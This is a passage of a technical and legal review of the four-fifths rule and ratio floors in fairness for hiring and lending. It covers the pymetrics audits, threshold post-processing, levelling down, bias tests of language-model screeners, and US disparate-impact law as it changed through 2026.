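SAFER leaves the unconstrained model almost unchanged if every gap is far below the threshold, and its filter has no effect if every subgroup crosses the threshold. In experiments on three benchmark data sets and several variants designed to break the method, it traded off fairness and accuracy better than its competitors where subgroups were sparse, and it preserved accuracy where there was no significant disparity.

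SAFER's penalty applies to gaps, but the paper lists disparate impact among the criteria its measure can handle. Applied to a ratio floor, the same idea would penalise a pair of groups only when the whole confidence interval for their ratio lies below 0.8. In the original three-group example, with 1,000 people per group, the lowest ratio is 0.72 and the upper end of its confidence interval is 0.798, so the penalty would be almost zero even though the measured ratio fails the four-fifths rule.

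The filter protects small subgroups least. Suppose a classifier accepts 10% of most applicants but only 5% of a subgroup of 24 people. The gap is less than one standard error, so SAFER would almost entirely ignore it, even though members of the subgroup are half as likely to be accepted as everyone else. At these rates, a subgroup needs about 140 members before the gap reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. A plain floor would catch this disparity, but it would also catch many that are due only to chance.

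## From 2019: what happened when ratio floors were tested and deployed

Computer scientists have tested most of their methods for enforcing a floor only on old census, credit and court records. The hiring vendor pymetrics sold models that had to meet a floor of 0.8 before an employer could use them. It built many models and discarded the ones that failed, which is simpler than using a surrogate or a band search.

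Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics made a model for one job:

1. The employer had 50 to 100 of its best performers in the job play twelve online games.
2. pymetrics trained an SVM to tell these employees apart from a sample of other players, using measurements of how people played and no demographic data.
3. A program searched for the combination of measurements that gave the most predictive and least biased model.
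4. To measure bias, pymetrics ran each model on a separate "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and sex, with equal shares from each group. The lowest pass rate had to be at least 0.8 of the highest, for race and for sex. The model had to meet this floor both when it passed the top half of scores and when it passed the top 30%.
5. If no model both met the floor and predicted well enough, pymetrics deployed none.

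In 2020, Wilson and colleagues read the code for seven finished pymetrics models and had the complete data for one. They also fed the company's program made-up employee data to see whether a dishonest employer could get a biased model past the ratio test. Each time, the program found either no acceptable model or one that met the floor. They concluded that pymetrics enforced the floor as it claimed.

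pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and four pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex, and they didn't check how the models treated real applicants after deployment.

The floor covered only the cut-offs that pymetrics tested. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, a fuller report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, tested other cut-offs on the model whose data they had. The model met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, but not at the 90th. An employer that used it to interview only the top tenth of applicants would therefore have failed the rule, even though the model had passed pymetrics' test.

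### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained pymetrics's records of 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics's own researchers had pooled applications from all employers and found no racial gap large enough to draw scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled the data. The model recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

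They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job. A position counted as having adverse impact against a group if the group's selection rate was less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group and the gap was significant in a z-test. The results in the last two columns are corrected for testing hundreds of positions.

| Group | Pooled rate | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction | Share of the group's applications going to the corrected list |
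|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged positions, or about four of the 82 flagged for Black applicants. The actual number of false alarms may be somewhat higher, because comparing each group with the best-performing group tends to exaggerate gaps.

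Most of the 82 failures were clearly below the floor. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the best group's rate in these positions, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Since no group's rate can exceed 100%, the average ratio, weighted by applications, was at most 0.71.

The flagged positions were also large, with about 490 Black applications each, compared with an average of fewer than 170 in the other positions tested. This is partly because the test detects a gap more easily in a large pool. Suppose a position has 300 White applicants, 60% of them recommended, and 30 Black applicants. Even without the correction, the gap is significant only if the rate for Black applicants is below about 42%, a ratio of 0.69. Small positions could therefore fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin without appearing in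 the table.

The models did much better on sex. After correction, 1.8% of positions had adverse impact against women, and one position had it against men. However, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women as a subgroup. pymetrics's standard test checked race and sex separately, not in combination.

A ratio computed for each position also can't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than expected if the models' decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to employers' reliance on one vendor. They had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant would have passed at least 52, so the people rejected for all ten positions would have been recommended for others.

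### How pooling hides a failing job

A pooled ratio can hide failures in individual jobs in two ways. In the first, jobs that favour one group cancel out jobs that favour another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Men and women could have equal overall rates even though each job excludes one sex.

In the second case, the groups apply to different jobs. Suppose an easy job accepts 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants, and a hard job accepts 40% and 30%. Both have a ratio of 0.75 and fail. If White applicants split evenly between the two jobs and 90% of Black applicants choose the easy one, the pooled rates are 60% and 57%, a ratio of 0.95, although Black applicants have a lower acceptance rate in both jobs.

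Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the failures. Black applicants' average ratio was above 0.8 in every occupational group except architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 across eight positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. They note that New York City's worked example for vendors seems to merge data from several employers, which would hide such failures.

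### Passing the test and failing in use

Bommasani and colleagues' records can help test only some of the explanations for how a company that enforced a floor of 0.8 could end up with ratios this low.

The most likely cause is that the people who apply for a given job differ from the bias group. Suppose a model favors quick reactions, and the Black and White players in the bias group are equally quick, so the model passes. The same model may fail at an employer whose advertisement attracts White students and Black applicants in their fifties. Wilson and colleagues warned in 2021 that the bias group might not resemble a job's applicants.

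The records allow a direct test of this explanation, because the 1,746 positions shared 555 models. If a model meets the floor at one position and misses it by a wide margin at another, the difference must come from the applicants or from chance. Another test would be to run every model on the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did this for their study of repeated rejections, but with only 939 usable applicants. At the 3.6% share of Black applicants in the full data, about 34 of them would be Black, far too few to estimate a ratio.

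Luck in the original test is a weaker explanation. If the bias group had 2,000 people of each race and about half of them passed, a measured ratio of 0.80 would mean a true ratio between about 0.75 and 0.86. Searching through many combinations of measurements makes a lucky pass more likely, but hiding a 29-point gap would take a great deal of luck. pymetrics could have checked for this by testing each chosen model on new players.

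A difference in cut-offs doesn't explain much either, because Bommasani and colleagues counted applicants as recommended if they scored above 0.5, close to one of the two cut-offs pymetrics tested.

Some clients asked for changes to the process, and pymetrics was willing to replace the four-fifths test with a different criterion. One of the seven audited models had a heavily modified process. None of the fields that Bommasani and colleagues describe records which test a model had to pass, so only the vendor could check this.

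pymetrics also said that it re-tested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The records include dates and model identifiers, so a researcher could look for models that failed and stayed in use. Nobody has reported doing so.

These records have other limits. Only 40% of applicants had a recorded race, although pymetrics had told its auditors that over 75% of players filled in its demographic survey. Employers could stop pymetrics from collecting the information, which may account for part of the difference. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they couldn't say whether an employer could have justified the gaps. They also had no models built without the floor, so they couldn't tell whether it had prevented much larger gaps or made little difference.

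### A ratio near 1, and ten times as many predicted defaults

Pymetrics applied its floor when choosing a model. Another common approach adjusts a finished model's thresholds. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's version, ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations that included court, health, school and lending data. Each run required either demographic parity (equal positive rates across groups) or equalised odds (equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups). None imposed a ratio floor, but Narla calculated the ratios afterwards.

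Narla compared borrowers by income, using loans from the company Lending Club. The model predicted default, so a positive decision was bad for the borrower. Before the adjustment, which appears to have imposed demographic parity, the model flagged the poorest quarter 2.78 times as often as the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97. But the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate of 20%.

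The ratio changed mainly because the rates rose. The gap between the most and least flagged groups shrank only from 2.4 points to 1.8.

The disparity nearly disappears if one counts the borrowers who were not flagged. The original figures imply that the model cleared about 96% of the poorest quarter and 99% of the richest, a ratio of 0.98. A lender that approved everyone the model cleared would already have satisfied the four-fifths rule. After the adjustment, it would have refused about 40% of applicants in every group, and the ratio of approval rates would have hardly changed.

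The fairness constraint is probably not the only cause. ThresholdOptimizer also switched the objective to balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defaulters the model catches and the share of good borrowers it clears. The best threshold for this objective is the overall default rate, which at Lending Club means flagging anyone with a predicted risk above about 20%, instead of 50%. A model with the same objective and no fairness constraint would also have flagged many more people. Narla acknowledges the problem but didn't test such a model.

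Loans to farm businesses followed the same pattern. The model's predicted default rate rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, compared with an actual rate of 5%. The ratio between the predicted rates for partnerships and corporations went from 0.65 to 1.04, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points.

The census results look better. Narla compared the rate at which each racial group was predicted to have a high income with the rate for White respondents. Five groups started with a ratio below 0.8, and four of them rose above it.

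| Group | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Multiracial | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| American Indian | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Other | 0.42 | just under 0.80 |

These runs imposed equalised odds, which raises the ratio only as a side effect. If every group has the same true positive rate T and false positive rate F, a group's positive rate is

F + (T − F)·π,

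where π is the share of its members who really have a positive label. The fixed amount F brings the groups' positive rates closer together in proportion. With T = 75% and F = 25%, groups with true shares of 40% and 28% get positive rates of 45% and 39%. The ratio of the true shares is 0.70, and the ratio of the positive rates is 0.87. But nothing in equalised odds guarantees 0.8, and the group labelled "Other" didn't reach it. There were also only 33 Pacific Islanders in the test data, so their ratio is very uncertain.

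Across all eight evaluations, the demographic parity constraint narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5. Measurement problems explain the five cases above 20 points where the constraint failed. Four came from tiny groups, such as a single Native American defendant in the court data, and disappeared when Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 test records. The fifth came from choosing thresholds on the same records used to train the model. When thresholds were chosen on separate records, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3.

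### Levelling down

Raising every group's refusal rate can satisfy a fairness measure and leave everyone worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods often reach equality by levelling down, which harms the better-off group without helping anyone.

Their main example is an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can lower the threshold for Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point, lowering it further produces too many false alarms. A developer who still wants to close the gap can then raise the threshold for white patients, but the program will miss more of their cancers without helping any Black patients.

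Levelling down happens because, as the three-group example showed, reversing a few uncertain decisions in each group reduces accuracy less than reversing many in the worse-off group alone. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of Fairlearn and AIF360 and found that both reached parity by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most methods reduced the gap by making the model worse at finding positive cases in every group.

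Such losses are easy to overlook because developers tend to report disparity as a single number. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to this practice, and the Lending Club ratios illustrate its danger. Reporting each group's rates before and after the change would have made the problem obvious immediately.

One reply to the objection is that some goods are scarce. If an employer has ten jobs, it can give one more to a woman only by giving one fewer to a man, so the man's loss does help somebody. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this for jobs, university places and similar goods, where taking some from the better-off group may be necessary to remove an entrenched advantage. They don't accept it for medical diagnosis, since finding one patient's cancer doesn't use up the ability to find another's.

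They also acknowledge that levelling down can work as a protest. Benton County in Oregon, facing a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the question. A developer could likewise hold back a model's performance for the largest group of customers to give the company a reason to improve it for everyone. But they argue that developers rarely have such a plan, and that most levelling down in machine learning is accidental.

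A ratio floor below 1 is less exposed to the leveling-down objection than exact equality because it leaves part of the gap in place. But it can still level down completely when all the uncertain decisions are in the better-off group.

### Minimum rates for each group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rate constraints. A developer sets the lowest acceptable rate, such as the share of cancers found or applicants accepted, and requires every group to reach it.

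For positive rates, the condition is r_i ≥ m for every group i. Unlike the target under a ratio floor, a fixed minimum doesn't move when the best group's rate falls, so lowering anyone's rate is no help. The thresholds become

t_i = 1/2 − μ_i/(2p_i),

where μ_i is the price on group i's minimum and p_i is its share of the population. No threshold rises above 1/2, so nobody loses a positive decision because of the constraint.

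In the three-group example, with rates of 50%, 42% and 36%, a minimum rate of 40% raises C's rate to 40% and leaves the others unchanged. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest becomes 0.8, as under the four-fifths floor. The error rate rises by 0.04 points, compared with 0.03 under that floor, so avoiding levelling down adds only 0.01 points of error in this case.

The approach is much less appealing when places are limited. If the employer can accept only 1,280 of the 3,000 applicants, giving C 40 more places means taking 40 from the other groups. The most accurate solution takes 20 from A and 20 from B, leaving A, B and C with rates of 48%, 40% and 40%. Group B loses places even though it was never the best-off group.

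A minimum rate also doesn't limit inequality above it. A classifier that accepts 95% of one group and 40% of another meets a 40% minimum, with a ratio of 0.42. Somebody has to choose a new minimum for each kind of decision, since 40% would be absurd for a job with two vacancies. A developer can combine a minimum rate with a ratio floor by setting the minimum at 0.8 times the best group's rate in the unconstrained model. This achieves the four-fifths ratio without lowering any group's rate, if there are enough places.

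### When a floor improves the selection

The result that a floor can only reduce accuracy assumes a decision-maker who knows everyone's true probability of a positive label. Employers work with estimates, which may be more accurate for some groups than for others. Emelianov and colleagues (2020) showed that a ratio floor can then improve the selection, even if the estimates aren't biased against anyone.

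Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have the same distribution of true quality, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An employer sees each person's quality plus random error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, perhaps because the test was developed on people like those in A. The employer wants to hire the best 10% of all applicants.

An employer that hires the people with the highest scores takes too many from B. B's scores contain larger errors, so more of them are very high by luck. A person from A with a score of 1.6 has an expected quality of about 1.3, while a person from B with the same score has an expected quality of 0.8. Replacing some of the lowest-scoring hires from B with people from A who just missed the cut-off therefore improves the workforce, and a ratio floor does this.

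| How the employer selects | A's rate | B's rate | Min-ratio | Average quality of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 7.4% | 12.6% | 0.59 | 1.358 |
| Highest scores, floor of 0.8 | 8.9% | 11.1% | 0.80 | 1.389 |
| Highest scores, equal rates | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 | 1.405 |
| Highest expected quality | 12.6% | 7.4% | 0.59 | 1.421 |
| Highest expected quality, floor of 0.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0.80 | 1.416 |

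The last two rows describe an employer that knows how noisy each group's scores are and adjusts for it. That employer does best without a floor, as the earlier theory predicts. The floor helps only because it partly corrects the mistake of ignoring the noise. An employer that could measure the noise would do better to adjust for it directly, but one that doesn't know about the noise can still apply a floor.

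The floor also moves places towards the group that the test measures well. If that is the majority, the minority loses places, which a supporter of the four-fifths rule might not expect. When an employer accepts most applicants, the noisily measured group has the lower positive rate instead. With 90% accepted, though, the rates are 93% and 87%, a ratio of 0.94, so a floor of 0.8 has no effect.

### Language models as screeners

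By 2026 some employers could ask a general-purpose language model to judge a candidate instead of training a classifier. Researchers usually test such a screener by swapping the names on identical profiles, as Morla and colleagues did with four models and six combinations of race and sex. They also varied the instructions, telling the model either to decide at once, to reason first, to imagine a debate between two reviewers or to ask for more information. They collected 7,909 decisions in total.

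In hiring, the differences that held up in their tests were 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated answers to the same prompt. If a model's scores follow a bell curve and it accepts a profile half the time, a shift of 0.31 standard deviations would raise the acceptance rate to about 62%, a ratio of about 0.8. The shift would change very few outcomes for profiles with a clearer decision, so the ratio over an ordinary pool of applicants would be much closer to 1.

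Morla and colleagues also found an error in their earlier draft that could affect other audits. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so chance would produce nearly all of that gap.

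Studies differ on which group fares worst. White men's names scored lowest in Morla and colleagues' hiring results, while another study they cite found that Black women's names got the least favourable advice. They also cite evidence that instructing a model to avoid bias works in simple tests but stops working when the prompt contains realistic detail about the job.

A name-swapping test shows only whether a model reacts to the name, because all the other facts in the profiles are identical. Real applicants from different groups also differ in their schools, previous jobs and writing style, so a screener could have a ratio of 1 in such a test and still fail the four-fifths rule with real applicants. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* measured the gap left by such differences, using an ordinary scoring model on census and court data. The method replaces a person's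 protected characteristics with those of the privileged group and checks whether the decision changes. Reviewing 5% of decisions found 55% of the people harmed because of their protected characteristics. Correcting those decisions still left the ratio below the legal standard, because the remaining features, such as education and working hours, also differed between the groups.

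## From 2018: the dispute over training to a ratio, and the law

Correcting individual decisions can leave the ratio of positive rates well below 0.8, so a developer who wants to reach 0.8 has to build, choose or adjust the model with the ratio in mind. Researchers disagree about whether developers should do this. Since 2025 the US government has argued that changing decisions to reach a ratio is itself discrimination.

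### A floor as an early check

In 2018 IBM released AIF360 and the University of Chicago released Aequitas, free toolkits that let developers test a model against the four-fifths threshold. Elizabeth Anne Watkins and Jiahao Chen surveyed such software in the 2024 version of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. By February 2022 developers had downloaded four free toolkits about 675,000 times, and three of the four suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas's makers told users that a disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 counted as fair. The hiring vendor pymetrics, which published its own testing tool, called 0.8 the legal requirement that the EEOC enforces.

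This was a mistake about the law, but there is still a practical argument for testing against a floor. A court examines a hiring tool after it has been used to reject applicants, while a developer can measure the ratio before anyone applies and hold back a model that falls below the floor, as pymetrics did.

The test can also detect bias when the training data come from a biased employer. Suppose equally qualified men and women apply for a job, and the employer has been hiring 40% of the men and 20% of the women. A model that copies those decisions perfectly makes no errors for either group, so comparing error rates doesn't reveal the bias, but the min-ratio of 0.5 does. Raghavan and Kim, who criticise the four-fifths rule, accept this advantage.

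They also accept that such tests can push firms to look harder for a good model. Computer scientists have found that several models can be about equally accurate on the same data but differ a lot in how unevenly they select across groups. A firm that stops at the first accurate model may never notice that another would have excluded fewer people with almost no loss of accuracy.

### A screen used as a target

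Watkins and Chen object that developers treat the four-fifths rule, a first screen for regulators, as if it were the whole legal analysis. In machine learning, "disparate impact" became the name of the ratio, and toolkits report a pass or a fail. The 80% threshold has less authority than such a result suggests. One participant recalled that the California committee that proposed it was compromising between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. In a 2021 case, a federal court decided that an employer couldn't defeat a claim just by satisfying the four-fifths rule. The main fair-lending regulations don't mention the rule, though vendors sell lenders software that applies it.

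A bare ratio leaves out job-relatedness and less discriminatory alternatives, the later steps of a disparate-impact case. Three invented hiring models show how much this matters:

- The first has a min-ratio of 0.82 and predicts nothing about job performance. It passes the floor. With enough applicants, though, the gap is statistically significant, and the employer has no justification to offer a court.
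- The second has a min-ratio of 0.7, predicts performance well, and has no equally good alternative. It fails the floor, although an employer could lawfully use it.
- The third predicts performance as well as the second and has a min-ratio of 0.97. Once it exists, an employer that insists on keeping the second is in trouble.

A training program with a floor of 0.8 would also be indifferent between the third model and an equally accurate one at 0.81.

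Watkins and Chen expect the measure to get worse as firms optimise for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. They also see a moral hazard, because meeting 0.8 takes much less effort than the work expected under the law, such as finding out why a disparity arises. Firms can skip that work by editing the data until the ratio passes, as some toolkits allow. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that they have no data on how the toolkits have affected people.

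Raghavan and Kim make the related argument that a ratio computed in court describes what happened to real applicants, while one computed during development depends on the developer's guess about who will apply and on data the developer picks. Suppose a model passes 50% of 1,000 white test players and 36% of 1,000 Black ones, a ratio of 0.72. If the firm adds 100 Black players and 80 of them pass, the Black rate becomes 440 out of 1,100, or 40%. The ratio rises to 0.8 with no change to the model. A firm worried about a significance test can use less data. At the original rates, z is 6.3 with 1,000 people per group but only 1.4 with 50.

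For some tools, it's unclear who belongs in the calculation. Raghavan and Kim describe software that searches a platform's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, none of whom applied. Suppose three of the ten are women. The ratio is 0.43 if the pool is everyone on the platform and half of them are women, but 1 if the pool is everyone in the industry and 30% of them are women.

They are also uneasy about automatic enforcement. Industrial psychologists have long checked selection tests against the four-fifths rule, but a person then weighed the result against the test's validity and decided whether to change the test. A program that trains a model under a minimum ratio makes this trade-off itself. It may choose a model that relies heavily on where people went to school, and a developer who would have objected may not find out.

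Raghavan and Kim don't want to abolish the ratio. They would keep it in audits and add three tests that a developer can run only before deployment, while it still has outcomes for everyone in its data:

1. Predictive validity, or how well the model predicts the outcome.
2. Differential validity, or whether it predicts equally well for each group.
3. Subgroup calibration, or whether people with the same score turn out equally well whatever their group.

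Any bias in the recorded outcomes carries over into these tests but not into the ratio, so the tests and the ratio each cover a weakness of the other. Raghavan and Kim add that passing an audit should never protect a firm from a later lawsuit, because firms would then choose test data that let them pass. They disagree with supporters of a floor mostly about whether reaching 0.8 is enough. The adverse impact that pymetrics's models had on real applicants suggests that it often isn't.

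### *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores

Whether an employer may act on a low ratio is a separate legal question, and the main case on it is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, a min-ratio of 0.59. On the lieutenant's exam, the rates were 58%, 32% and 20%, a min-ratio of 0.34. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results, so nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

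The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The majority held that rejecting the results because of the race of the people who had done well was disparate treatment. An employer may reject results for that reason only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A ratio far below four-fifths was not enough by itself, because the city would have lost such a case only if the exams weren't job related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

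The majority also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This matters for software because a developer who compares models before anyone has applied resembles an employer designing a test, while one who moves the cut-off after seeing the results resembles New Haven.

Congress's 1991 ban on score adjustments and different cut-offs by race or sex is stricter still, since it has no exception for employers that fear a lawsuit. In the three-group example, the most accurate way to meet a floor of 0.8 was to use a threshold of 0.517 for group A and 0.479 for group C. If an applicant from each of these groups had a predicted probability of 0.5, the employer would accept the one from C and reject the one from A solely because of their group, which is a clear case of different cut-offs. The ban doesn't apply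 to loans, but fair-lending law also forbids treating borrowers differently by race or sex.

Other ways of raising the ratio carry less risk because every applicant faces the same rule.

| How the developer raises the ratio | Use of group membership | Main legal objection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each group | Decides individual cases | Different cut-offs by group |
| Repairing scores so that each group has the same distribution | Changes each person's score | Adjusted scores |
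| Training an attribute-blind model under a floor | In training only | The model may infer the group and favour it |
| Choosing among attribute-blind models of similar accuracy | For measurement only | The developer chose with race in mind |

The safer methods usually lose more accuracy at a given floor. A blind model trained under a floor is also open to Lipton and colleagues' objection that it may reconstruct the group from other features. Choosing among finished models avoids this objection if nobody pushed the models towards features that stand in for race or sex.

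According to Raghavan and Kim, legal scholars disagree about whether a hiring model may use group membership, and developers are worried enough that they rarely use it. Training models that don't use group membership under a constraint is also uncommon. Developers commonly test a finished model, remove the inputs that contribute most to a gap between groups, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes.

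### New York City: publish the ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, doesn't require any particular ratio. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and publish the selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, but that ratio is useful evidence for any rejected applicant, and Raghavan and Kim note that the audit doesn't prevent a later discrimination suit.

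When a tool produces scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the city's rules compare the share of each category that scores above the median. This can make a selective employer's selection rates look more equal than they are. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with averages half a standard deviation apart, the published ratio is 0.67. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would select the lower-scoring group at 0.41 of the other's rate.

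Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### April 2025 to June 2026: the federal government changes sides

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, describes it as a rejection of disparate-impact liability. The order made enforcing such rules a low priority for federal agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money, reasoning that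 Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination.

Title VII is harder to change because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, so the EEOC changed what it enforces. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the commission decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. The commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can carry "inherent biases".

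In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the commission's reading of Title VII was constitutional. On 9 June, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office concluded that it wasn't, and that the Uniform Guidelines had adopted an unconstitutional reading of the law.

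The Office argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Nearly every hiring requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so if employers are liable for disparities alone, they will make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, as New Haven did. The government may not discriminate by race without an exceptional justification, and the Office argues that it may not pressure private employers into doing so either. The Office concludes that disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. For this last step, it relied on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that read the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

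The Office kept the three steps of a Title VII case but made each harder for the plaintiff.

| Step | Under the Uniform Guidelines | As the Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a disparate impact | A ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence | The plaintiff must show that the particular practice, and not outside factors, caused the disparity |
| Justifying the practice | The employer generally needs a validation study | Tests and background checks are presumed job related, and any plausible link to the job is enough |
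| Pointing to an alternative | The employer should look for equally valid procedures with less impact | The plaintiff must prove that the alternative is equally effective, including in cost |

The Office's opinion attacks the validation study required when an employer falls below four-fifths, for which the Guidelines list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation. It doesn't discuss the four-fifths figure itself, but without the study the ratio matters much less. If a screening model selected one group at 0.6 of another's rate, the Guidelines would have required the employer to validate it. As the Office reads Title VII, the employer would need only a plausible reason to think the score relates to the job, unless a plaintiff could prove that an equally good model had less impact.

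The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than *Ricci* on adjusting decisions. In its view, even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if the purpose is to change the racial balance. Taken literally, this covers a developer who picks one of two equally accurate race-blind models because its ratio is higher. But at the third step of a Title VII case, an employer can lose for refusing an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. An employer can hardly compare practices without looking at results by race, and the Office doesn't explain how the employer could safely act on the comparison.

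### The reply

On 1 July 2026 a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intent, because since 1964 it has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They point out that no other justice joined the Scalia concurrence, and that the *Ricci* majority had already worked out how the two kinds of discrimination claim fit together. They also consider *Callais*, a case about drawing electoral districts by race, too different to justify narrowing employment law.

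They also object that the Office has no evidence that disparate-impact law pushes employers into decisions based on race. The history of ratio floors offers some mixed evidence. pymetrics rejected models because of their results by race, so the pressure to look at race is real. But it did not set different cut-offs for applicants of different races, which Congress banned. New Haven did make a decision based on race, and it lost in court.

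The former officials call disparate-impact law one of the few legal guardrails that make employers check automated decisions for unjustified barriers. They fear the presumption of job-relatedness would let employers use AI tools that nobody has validated. This worry is serious for a model trained on a few dozen employees' game scores, because its link to the job is much easier to assert than to demonstrate. The presumption may do less harm for a typing test.

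### After the opinion

On 29 June the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had allowed employers to take race or sex into account in limited circumstances. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, so an employer that adjusts scores or thresholds by group has lost a possible defence. The Supreme Court decisions that permitted some voluntary affirmative action plans still stand.

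On 21 July the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports the commission's argument that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that these reports and the record-keeping parts of the Uniform Guidelines have been the legal basis on which employers ask applicants for their race and sex. The EEOC plans to rescind both. If an employer stops asking, neither it nor its software vendor nor a plaintiff can calculate a min-ratio.

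On 31 July the federal government's personnel office, OPM, issued an interim rule that removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. Federal agencies must still use selection methods that are job related and based on a sound analysis of the job. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records, the practice at issue in *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

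### What still applies in December 2026

In October, the EEOC sent its proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review. It had split the work into two rulemakings, one for the interpretive parts, which include the four-fifths rule, and one for record-keeping. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final action on the interpretive parts in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. On that timetable, the Guidelines are still in the Code of Federal Regulations in early December. The EEOC has said that its rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

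Rescinding the Guidelines would not repeal disparate-impact law. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion doesn't bind the courts, and the 1991 text of Title VII remains in force. A rejected applicant still has to file a charge with the EEOC, but can sue even if the agency does nothing. Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep checking that their selection criteria are job related. Losing the four-fifths rule may change little in court, because it was never the legal test.

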